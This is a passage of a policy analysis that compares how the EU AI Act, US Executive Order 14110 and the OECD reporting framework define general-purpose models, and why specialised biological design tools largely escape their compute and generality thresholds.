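The OECD launched a simpler version of the framework on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) said that the changes extend the framework's reach "beyond large model developers" to other developers and to organisations that use AI, especially smaller companies. The new questionnaire sorts organisations by role, as model developers, application developers or deployers, rather than by the hazards of what they build.

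By the time of the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new version. The OECD's list includes two that are closer to specialised science than most earlier filers: Qubit Pharmaceuticals, a French drug-discovery company, and the CEA, France's public research body for atomic and alternative energy. Neither had a published report by 19 November 2026.

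## The EU AI Act negotiations over general-purpose models

Companies that break the EU AI Act can face fines, so its definitions matter more than those of the White House commitments or the G7 code. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021, about nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament then prepared their own versions. The three institutions negotiated a common text in the second half of 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

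### Early drafts based on use

The Commission's draft classified AI systems mainly by what their providers intended them to do. Its high-risk category, reproduced in *AI act* beside Parliament's amendments of June 2023, included systems "intended to assist judicial authorities in researching and interpreting facts and the law". It also included systems that select job applicants, grade students or assess whether people can repay a loan. The Commission proposed no separate rules for models with many uses.

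This method suits specialised systems fairly well, because most of them have an obvious purpose. The Commission could have listed designing proteins or toxic molecules as a high-risk use, but it did not. Even a longer list would have covered misuse poorly, since the intended purpose of the 2022 molecule generator was to find medicines.

The Council adopted its version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* reports that the Council added a section on AI systems that "can be used for many different purposes". The new rules still depended on use. Lewis Silkin's *The EU agrees that artificial intelligence should be closely regulated* explains that some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI that became part of a high-risk system, once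 later legislation had specified how. These rules would have covered a protein design tool only if it had many purposes and was linked to a listed high-risk use.

### Parliament's exclusion of narrow models

Parliament moved the focus from uses to the underlying model. Its working draft of April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, set three conditions for a "foundational model". The model had to be trained on "broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein data would probably not have qualified, because its data would have been too narrow.

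The draft also explicitly excluded narrow systems. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law), systems that were built for "a limited set of applications" and could not be adapted much beyond them "should not be considered foundational models".

Several of the duties that did not apply to these systems would have been relevant to a dangerous biology model. Providers of foundational models were to look for foreseeable risks to health and safety, with help from independent experts, and reduce them. They were also to check the identity of their business customers and monitor public reports of incidents. The draft also included an early form of compute threshold, defining "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold". A new AI Office would set the number and keep a record of such runs.

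On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. The adopted text used the term "foundation model" and kept the exclusion, now in recital 60g. The exclusion covered pre-trained models that were intended for a "narrower, less general, more limited set of applications" and could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Parliament added a reason that was not in the April draft, excluding these models "because of their greater interpretability which makes their behaviour less unpredictable".

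Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Parliament's reason makes sense for a simple program with a few functions, but not for the leading biology models. AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion have a narrow range of uses, but both are deep neural networks that are hard to interpret. Predictable behaviour can also be dangerous, as when the 2022 molecule generator produced the toxic designs its users had asked for.

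Parliament did not discuss dangerous narrow models in recital 60g or suggest which law would apply to them. Anderljung and colleagues also excluded narrow models a month later, but they expected other laws to deal with the dangerous ones.

Parliament therefore excluded narrow models deliberately, but neither version of the recital suggests that it was thinking of models that could help someone make a weapon. The examples in April were "components, modules, or simple multi-purpose AI systems". Much of recital 60g concerns companies that build products on another company's foundation model. These companies have little control over its development and little bargaining power, and Parliament wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between them and the model's provider. Specialised protein tools rarely create that problem, so drafters concerned with the division of responsibility had little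 reason to think about biology.

### The talks of autumn 2023

In autumn 2023, negotiators considered dividing models into tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, and argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than the technology itself. The dispute was about how strictly to regulate general models, and neither Parliament's position nor that of the three governments would have brought a specialised model into the new rules.

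Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning one able to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". The presidency described the duties for these models as "very limited". Providers could follow an approved code of practice to show that they complied, which partly gave the three governments what they wanted.

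The compromise had a higher tier for models "with systemic risk". A model would be presumed to have the capabilities for this tier if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had given as an example in July. The presidency also proposed to consider reach, presuming significant market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users is a poor guide to the danger of a biology model, which one capable group could use to do serious harm.

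The presidency justified the higher tier by noting that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. Parliament had relied on the same idea in June, when it described narrow models as less unpredictable. Both institutions worried that general models might do things nobody expected, a concern that did not cover a specialised model with a known dangerous skill.

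The institutions reached a political agreement in early December. According to JD Supra's *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act*, it gave providers of foundation models new duties, separate from those for AI systems in general. The agreement kept the binding rules despite the objections, alongside the codes of practice. The enacted text sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure, and makes the number of business users only one of several factors the Commission may consider.

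### The enacted definition

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the final definition from Article 3(63) of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

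The final wording puts more stress on breadth than the November compromise, which does not contain the phrase "significant generality". It is more open than Parliament's April draft in one respect, because it does not require broad training data. A model trained only on proteins could in principle qualify through its capabilities. Recital 60g has no legal force, because the position that the European Parliament (2024) adopted in March of that year replaced the June amendments. The enacted recitals on general-purpose models do not repeat the sentence about narrow models, which are now excluded by the generality test.

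The legislators did not define "significant generality". Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. Self-supervision means the model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, as chatbots and some protein models do. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model and mentions text, audio, images and video as content they can generate.

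ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, shows how these recitals can conflict. It works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and can fill in whichever of these the user leaves out. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) point out that its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which is enough to meet the threshold in recital 98. The examples in recital 99, however, suggest that the legislators had much broader abilities in mind. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act is ambiguous about whether generality within one scientific field is enough.

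### How weapons risks enter the Act

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have fairly light duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models for such risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A general-purpose model enters this higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier. The Commission can also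 designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Whether a model falls in the tier therefore depends partly on how it compares with the most advanced models at the time. The Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve, and it can adjust the compute threshold.

The Act addresses CBRN risks as a form of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Recital 110 gives CBRN risks as an example, including ways a model could lower barriers to weapons development. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also describes CBRN attacks as a possible danger of the most advanced general-purpose models.

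Suppose a company trains a protein model with 10^26 FLOP, and the model can design new toxins but do little else. The presumption does not apply and the Commission cannot designate the model, because both provisions cover only general-purpose models. A chatbot trained with the same compute would be in the higher tier even if it were worse at designing toxins.

The legislators did have biology in mind to some extent. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, includes "biological sequences" among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider. The annex does not settle whether a model like ESM3 qualifies as general-purpose, because the mention of biological sequences could apply only to models such as a chatbot that also reads DNA. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, and Qureshi and colleagues both accept that a model must be general-purpose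 before the Commission can place it in the higher tier.

Even providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have considerable freedom in how they test for biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make the providers' evaluations hard to compare. It recommends more consistent assessments, but these would still apply only to models in the systemic-risk tier.

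### A biological design tool as a high-risk system

The Act kept the Commission's original approach of regulating AI systems by use and added new rules for general-purpose models. A biological design tool too narrow for the new rules could therefore still face strict duties if it qualified as a high-risk system, though in practice it rarely would.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. None of these covers the design of proteins, genomes or chemicals. Parliament's additions of June 2023 included systems for influencing elections and the recommender systems of large social media platforms, but none concerned weapons or laboratory science. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas.

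An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product-safety laws. These include the laws on machinery, medical devices and diagnostic tests, but not those on medicines. A program that proposes a new drug would not usually be a medical device, even though regulators will later examine the drug. A hospital test that used a protein predictor to diagnose patients might qualify, but the assessment would focus on patient safety, not on whether someone could use the predictor to improve a toxin.

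High-risk classification depends on the provider's intended use, which for a biological design tool is normally research or medicine. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this duty, like the testing in the White House commitments, applies only once a system falls within scope.

The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 97 separately excludes models from the general-purpose definition while developers use them only for research, development and prototyping, but the rules apply once a model goes on the market. Hopkins considers these exemptions narrow and argues that commercial biology models, such as the large version of ESM3, are not exempt.

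University tools are more likely to benefit. A provider makes a model available on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. A company that gives away a protein model to attract customers could meet this condition. A university laboratory that publishes a similar model with a research paper might not, even though anyone could download either model.

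### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 18 July, the European Commission had published guidelines on which models those duties cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission considered it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general, so it adopted an "indicative criterion" to help identify general models. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The US executive order used the same compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

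Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold because several models below 10^23 came from academic groups or non-profit organisations that trained them only for research. It thought these models were not representative of what the Act should cover. The change favoured academic developers generally, and many biological design tools come from academic laboratories.

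A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission illustrated the approach with models that each took 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose model? |
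|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Fills in missing parts of images | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generates music from text | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if it can do little else |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No, if it can do little else |

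None of the examples is a biological model. The closest is probably the model of physical systems, since predicting protein folding is partly a physics problem. The examples also confirm that training compute alone cannot make a specialised model general-purpose, since all of the task-specific models in the table used ten times the required amount.

### Arguments for including protein models

Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that the Commission treat protein sequences as a kind of language. ESM3 processes and generates strings of amino acids, and the indicative criterion does not specify human language. The Commission's decision to count computer code as text somewhat supports this argument.

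The Commission chose language because models that generate it can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and wrote that no other type of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that "language" here means human language. That seems the better reading, because a string of amino acids can be used to describe a protein but not to explain how to make it in a laboratory.

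Hopkins also suggested using the exception for models that are general despite failing the criterion. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that fold into a given structure and predict what a protein does. A biologist might well call these distinct tasks. The Commission accepts that text-to-image models may be general-purpose even though they produce only pictures, because the pictures can serve many purposes. The White House had made a similar allowance for image generators in July 2023.

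This is a stronger argument, but the Commission's examples limit it. A model that fills in missing parts of images does not count as general-purpose if it can do little else, however varied the images are. Someone could describe ESM3 as doing the same with proteins. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that the Commission expects few models to qualify this way.

Hopkins reports that the large version of ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, while Qureshi and colleagues give a similar figure for the smallest version. Hopkins is almost certainly right. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, so one pass over the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version. That version, the only one anyone can download, would then fail both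 the compute and language parts of the Commission's criterion, even though it has enough parameters for recital 98.

Classifying a protein model as general-purpose would not by itself require its provider to test it for weapons risks. Even the large version of ESM3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would have to designate it under Annex XIII before such testing was required. Until then, its provider's duties would cover documentation and copyright, which are not the main concerns with a model that can design proteins.

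Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. A more thorough solution would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that met a hazard test, including specialised ones, but this would need new legislation. Qureshi and colleagues base their case for regulating ESM3 on their own judgement that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They did not measure this, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

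### Changes since the guidelines

The European Commission has since proposed to simplify the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes the Commission describes include more central supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models, wider use of supervised testing and permission to process sensitive personal data to correct bias. None of these would bring a specialised biological model into scope. The amended Act, as reproduced in *Complete legal library*, still has six articles in its chapter on general-purpose models, as it did in 2024.

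New guidance has not filled the gap either. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, and the list includes no revision of the guidelines on general-purpose models and no guidelines specifically on biological models. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, but guidelines can only explain the uses listed in Annex III, not add new ones.

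The proposed European Biotech Act comes closer to addressing specialised hazardous AI systems. The Commission presented it on 16 December 2025, mainly to help the EU's health biotechnology industry grow. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission welcomes the "massive potential of AI for biotechnologies" and warns that easier access to biotechnology increases the potential for misuse. Its example is the misuse of synthetic DNA from dangerous pathogens, for which national screening rules differ or do not exist.

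The proposed EU Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk biotechnology products and for benchtop machines that make DNA, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. A biosecurity advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology. This monitoring could give the EU better evidence about specialised models, but it would not oblige developers to test them or restrict access. In June 2026, EU ministers reached a consensus on a Biotech Act directive, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*.

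Screening DNA orders could catch a dangerous design when someone tries to have it made, whichever kind of AI produced it. It would test the product, rather than the model, for hazards. It would do little about the toxic molecules of 2022, because small molecules can be made without ordering DNA.

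## The US executive order's definition and its separate threshold for biological models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 issued its code. Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model", and most biological and chemical design tools do not meet the definition. Section 4.2(b)(i) sets compute thresholds above which companies had to report to the government. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences is a thousand times lower than the general one, and none of the other four texts has a separate threshold for biology. The order leaves unclear whether a biological model above that threshold also had to meet the definition before its developer had to report.

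### A checklist of five conditions

The definition in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists five conditions joined by "and", so a model has to meet all of them.

| Condition in section 3(k) | Leading chatbot model | Typical biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Yes | No, mostly proteins or DNA |
| Generally uses self-supervision | Yes | Sometimes |
| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | Usually | Rarely |
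| Applies across a wide range of contexts | Yes | Doubtful, since all its uses are in biology |
| Performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or could easily be modified to do so | Possibly | Possibly |

The minimum size is ambiguous, because "at least tens of billions" of parameters could mean ten billion or twenty. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took it to mean ten. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of foundation models outside the definition. NTIA acknowledged that AI researchers generally use "foundation model" without any minimum size.

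The fifth condition is a fairly strict hazard test covering serious risks to security, the national economy, and public health or safety. A model with dangerous capabilities meets it even if the developer adds safeguards, and so does a model that is harmless as released but could easily be modified to do dangerous work. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of staff comments on the order, Paul Scharre explained that a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train but only a few hundred to modify. The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 fits this condition closely, since the researchers only had to change their generator's objective, but the generator would still not have met the conditions on broad data and range of contexts.

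### Weapons as the first example of risk

The White House gave three examples of seriously risky tasks: helping people to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These examples illustrate only the fifth condition, so a model that designs toxins would still have to meet the other four to count as a dual-use foundation model, even if it matched the first example perfectly.

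Like the G7's CBRN item, the first example, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", describes a danger more typical of chatbots. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a GovAI post, judged that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because the tools require scientific knowledge and programming skill.

Some specialists thought that large biological models could meet the whole definition. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) thought it covered both highly capable language models and "dual-use foundation" models in biology. On this view, data from a single science can count as broad. The protein model xTrimoPGLM is probably the best candidate from 2023 for meeting the definition. In *xTrimoPGLM*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) call it a foundation model. They trained its 100 billion parameters by self-supervision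 on about 940 million protein sequences and tested it on 18 tasks, including predicting protein structures, interactions and functions.

Whether that counts as a wide range of contexts depends on whether a model can be general within one field, a question that also arose over ESM3 and the EU AI Act. The order does not resolve it. "Broad data" ordinarily means something closer to the contents of the web than to a database of proteins, so the narrower reading seems more natural.

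The Johns Hopkins view would in any case help only with very large models. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, describes biological design tools with more than 10 billion parameters as "just now beginning to appear". Such models were certainly rare, but Meta's protein model ESM2 already had a version with 15 billion parameters in 2022. NTIA added that sufficiently capable tools "of any scale", including those too small to meet the order's size condition, should be discussed alongside dual-use foundation models because of the weapons risk.

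### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intention to, were to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
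- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Companies had to inform the government but did not need permission to train or release a model. Scharre pointed out that the order also did not specify what would happen if the government thought a company's safety measures were inadequate.

The Secretary of Commerce was to set "technical conditions" for deciding which models the duties covered. Until the Secretary did so, section 4.2(b)(i) applied them to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the developer trained it "using primarily biological sequence data". (Some copies of the order omit the superscript formatting, so the thresholds appear as 1026 and 1023.) The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not stay below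 a threshold by switching from one to the other.

According to CNAS, administration officials said they had chosen the general threshold of 10^26 operations to capture future systems and not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. The biological threshold, by contrast, was low enough to cover at least one existing model.

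Tim Fist, who had noticed in July that the White House commitments left out narrow systems, welcomed the biological threshold. He wrote in the CNAS comments that it was an attempt to capture "narrow" models, and that this "makes a lot of sense", because such models offered a fairly clear way to cause great harm in the near term. He cited the toxic-molecule experiment as an example, although the threshold would not have covered the generator used in it.

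The required reports suited chatbots better than biological tools. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on whether its model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. It did not have to run such tests. Halstead argued that red-teaming a biological tool could itself be dangerous. Testers of a chatbot mostly check whether it will repeat information that experts already have, but testers of a design tool might have to ask it for a new virus and then make the virus to see whether the design worked. A careful developer of a protein model might therefore have had few results to report.

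The order also requires "companies" to report on models, but "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report on large computing clusters. This wording suggests that a university did not have to report a model, however much compute it used for training. Halstead described the duty as applying to anyone who developed a model above the biological threshold, which is how the order would read if section 4.2(b)(i) stood alone.

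### A model large enough for one provision and too small for the other

The rule of thumb already applied to ESM3 shows how a model can pass the biological threshold without meeting the size condition:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For protein models, a token is usually one amino acid. Suppose a company trains a protein model with 5 billion parameters. Training on each token takes about 3 × 10^10 operations, so the model crosses 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens. It then passes the biological threshold but has only half the parameters needed for section 3(k), even on NTIA's generous reading, and more training would not add parameters.

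The example is realistic, though it would take an unusually long training run. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that public databases held around 7 billion protein sequences averaging 200 amino acids each, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. The company would have to train on all of these sequences more than twice. It could also add DNA sequences, which that total excludes.

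A larger model reaches the threshold with much less data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches it with about 170 billion tokens, while one with 1.4 billion, the size of the downloadable version of ESM3, needs about 12 trillion. A developer could therefore have avoided reporting by training a small model for a moderate time, though the model would probably have performed somewhat worse.

The formula does not specify which parts of training count, and the order refers only to the computing power used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting the main training run but not later fine-tuning, so that developers do not have to remeasure their models after every adjustment. Counting fine-tuning would have made little difference for most biological models, but it could push a model just below the threshold over it.

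### Two readings of the biological threshold

Whether the company with the 5-billion-parameter model had to report depends on how section 4.2(b) relates to the definition.

The threshold may have been an independent rule. The Secretary was to require compliance for "any model" above it, and the sentence does not mention dual-use foundation models, broad data or a minimum number of parameters. On this reading, the company had to report. Epoch AI also read the order this way, treating models above either threshold as subject to reporting until Commerce produced an official definition. Fist's comment that the lower threshold was aimed at narrow models also implies that a model could be covered without being general.

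The threshold may instead have applied only within the definition, selecting the dual-use foundation models large enough to be worth reporting. The sentence requires compliance with "these reporting requirements", meaning those in section 4.2(a), which all concern dual-use foundation models. If the threshold also covered other models, the companies responsible for them would have had a duty to report, but a literal reading of the requirements would have given them nothing to include. The technical conditions also look like a way to apply section 4.2(a) rather than extend it to a new class of models. On this reading, the 5-billion-parameter model was exempt.

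The independent reading is probably stronger. Lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives every provision some effect, and the filter reading would give the biological threshold very little. A model would have to be trained "primarily" on biological sequences and also on "broad data", and few models could satisfy both phrases unless "broad" means broad within biology. The drafters would also have had little reason to set the biological threshold so low if they expected only models with tens of billions of parameters to reach it.

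The independent reading is awkward too, because "any model" above 10^26 would include a chess program. Reporting one under a national defence law would be strange but would do little harm, and a chess program of that size was unlikely.

The known biological models above 10^23 operations in 2023 and 2024 had about 100 billion parameters each, so the number of parameters made no difference to whether they met the definition. Any dispute would have been over whether their data was broad and their uses wide-ranging. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed lasting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order four months later.

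### Biological models near the threshold in 2023 and 2024

Very few models were above the threshold. The table shows the largest ones that Epoch AI, Halstead and the developers describe.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | More than 10^24 | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | 120 billion | More than 10^23 | Yes, but trained mostly on text |
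| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | 10^22 or more | No |
| ProtBERT, ProtT5-XXL and Nucleotide Transformer | Various | 10^22 or more | No |

Chen and colleagues trained xTrimoPGLM, which has 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. This gives a training compute of 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The training data contained only about 200 billion amino acids, so the model must have gone through it roughly five times. Training ran from January to June 2023 on 768 graphics processors. Halstead put the hardware cost at around $1 million, which is a lot for a biology laboratory but far less than the budgets of the companies that build leading chatbots.

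xTrimoPGLM was the only model above the biological threshold in Epoch AI's analysis, and its developers were BioMap, a company based in China, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Commerce Department would have had great difficulty making them report. When Biden signed the order, the lower threshold may therefore not have covered any known model from a US company.

That changed in 2024 with ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale. The company announced in *ESM3* that it had trained the model with more than 10^24 operations, which it believed was the most compute ever used for a biological model. One pass over the 771 billion tokens in the training data would take about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, so the company's figure implies a little over two passes. The largest version was well above the US threshold, but the 1.4-billion-parameter version would have needed about 15 passes to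 reach it.

The order also does not define "biological sequence data", so it is unclear whether the term covers all of ESM3's training data. EvolutionaryScale converted each three-dimensional structure in that data into a string of letters so that the model could process it like a sequence. A developer might argue that structures are not sequence data, so the model was not trained "primarily" on such data. The argument seems weak for ESM3, since every structure describes a protein sequence, but it would be stronger for a tool trained only on the positions of atoms.

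When Epoch AI did its analysis, more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The group found that training compute for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the leading developers would have needed about a year to go from 10^22 to 10^23 operations.

Growth appears to have been slower than this. Villalobos and Atanasov, who later expanded Epoch AI's dataset to more than 360 models, found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. Halstead had expected costs to limit growth. He calculated that at the earlier rate, hardware for the largest training run would cost about $400 million in 2026 and $2.7 billion in 2027, which few developers of biological tools could afford. He listed only three public models above 10^23 operations in 2024: xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Galactica.

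### Hazardous systems that the threshold missed

Galactica, the third model on Halstead's list, probably did not have to be reported. It is a language model for science, and its training data included protein and DNA databases. But Epoch AI pointed out that biological data made up less than half of the total, so its developer had not trained it "primarily" on such data.

The same gap could have applied to much larger models. Epoch AI described a general model trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training data could include every known protein sequence, and these would make up only about a seventh of the total. The model would fall outside the biological threshold because its data was too general, and it would use only a tenth of the computation needed to reach the general threshold. Epoch AI thought such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller models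 that had to be reported.

Most specialised tools used too little training compute to reach the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times more training compute than specialised protein models such as AlphaFold. RFdiffusion and similar design tools were therefore unlikely to be close to the threshold, even if a regulator counted protein structures as sequence data.

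A biological tool trained with little compute may still be dangerous. Halstead argued that compute is a less reliable guide to danger for these tools than for chatbots, because the tools vary so widely in what they do. A small model could help substantially with one narrow task, such as predicting whether a virus would evade a vaccine. The relevant data might also be small, since Epoch AI's figures show that viruses account for only about 2% of the proteins in UniProtKB, one of the main databases. A model trained only on viral proteins could use far less compute than a general protein model and be more useful to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

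The threshold also did not depend on what a large model had learned. Developers would have had to report a model trained on plant enzymes with 2 × 10^23 operations, at least on the independent reading. The threshold used biological data as a rough sign of hazard and compute as a rough sign of ability.

The order set no lower threshold for chemical models. A molecule generator is trained on chemical structures rather than DNA, RNA or amino acid sequences, so only the general threshold of 10^26 applied to it. The 2022 generator was almost certainly far too small to reach it. The White House named chemical weapons in section 3(k), but its reporting thresholds gave the government no practical way to learn about a specialised system for designing them.

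A specialised cyber tool, such as a program trained to find weaknesses in software, could in principle contribute to the second kind of risk named in the definition, but it too would have been covered only if its training passed 10^26 operations. Under a separate provision on cyberattacks, Section 4.2(c), US cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold was also 10^26 operations, and the model had to be trained on a computing cluster above a certain capacity. Fist noted that a foreign developer could avoid being reported by training an equally powerful model on a smaller cluster for longer.

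### Studies of biological AI and the screening of DNA orders

Other parts of the order addressed weapons risks but did not depend on the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI could produce outputs that posed threats such as nuclear, chemical or biological ones. As Epoch AI noted, Section 4.7 required agencies to review the security risks of releasing their data, including the risk that someone could use it to train AI systems that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

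Section 4.4 covers only CBRN threats, especially biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to develop such weapons. Its report to the president was to identify the types of model that posed a risk and recommend how to oversee their training, release and use. The order thus left open which models were dangerous, so the department could name a small protein model or a chemistry program if the evidence supported it.

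The order required the Department of Defense to commission a second study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, on the biosecurity risks of AI. The study was explicitly to include "generative AI models trained on biological data", and the order set no minimum size for them. It was also to examine the risks of training such models on government-held pathogen data, and how AI could make biology safer.

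CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Homeland Security had released its assessment by the middle of 2024 and that the National Academies committee had begun meeting that June. Three specialists on a CSET panel the same month stressed that such studies should compare what people can do with and without AI tools. They also wanted separate assessments for different kinds of model, because a specialised system may help different people than a chatbot would, and in different ways.

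Section 4.4(b) dealt with the screening of orders for custom DNA, which many laboratories buy from commercial suppliers. Before making the DNA, a supplier can check the customer and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. US government guidance had recommended such checks since 2010, but suppliers did not have to follow it.

The order required the White House science office to write a screening framework within 180 days. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require their grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The science office produced the framework in 2024. After Trump revoked the original order, a later executive order renewed the funding condition, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

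Like the screening in the proposed EU Biotech Act, these measures apply no matter what kind of AI produced a design, but they have gaps. In an earlier guide to the order, CSET noted that the funding condition would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker without a federal grant. Lists of dangerous sequences are also likely to be incomplete, and a design tool could change a sequence enough to avoid a match while keeping it as harmful or making it more so.

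## What became of the US threshold for biological models

The duty to report large biological models lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department surveyed AI companies in January 2024, but the law keeps their answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer reported a biological model. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule that left biological models to a separate survey. President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed the duty before the department finalised the rule.

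### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

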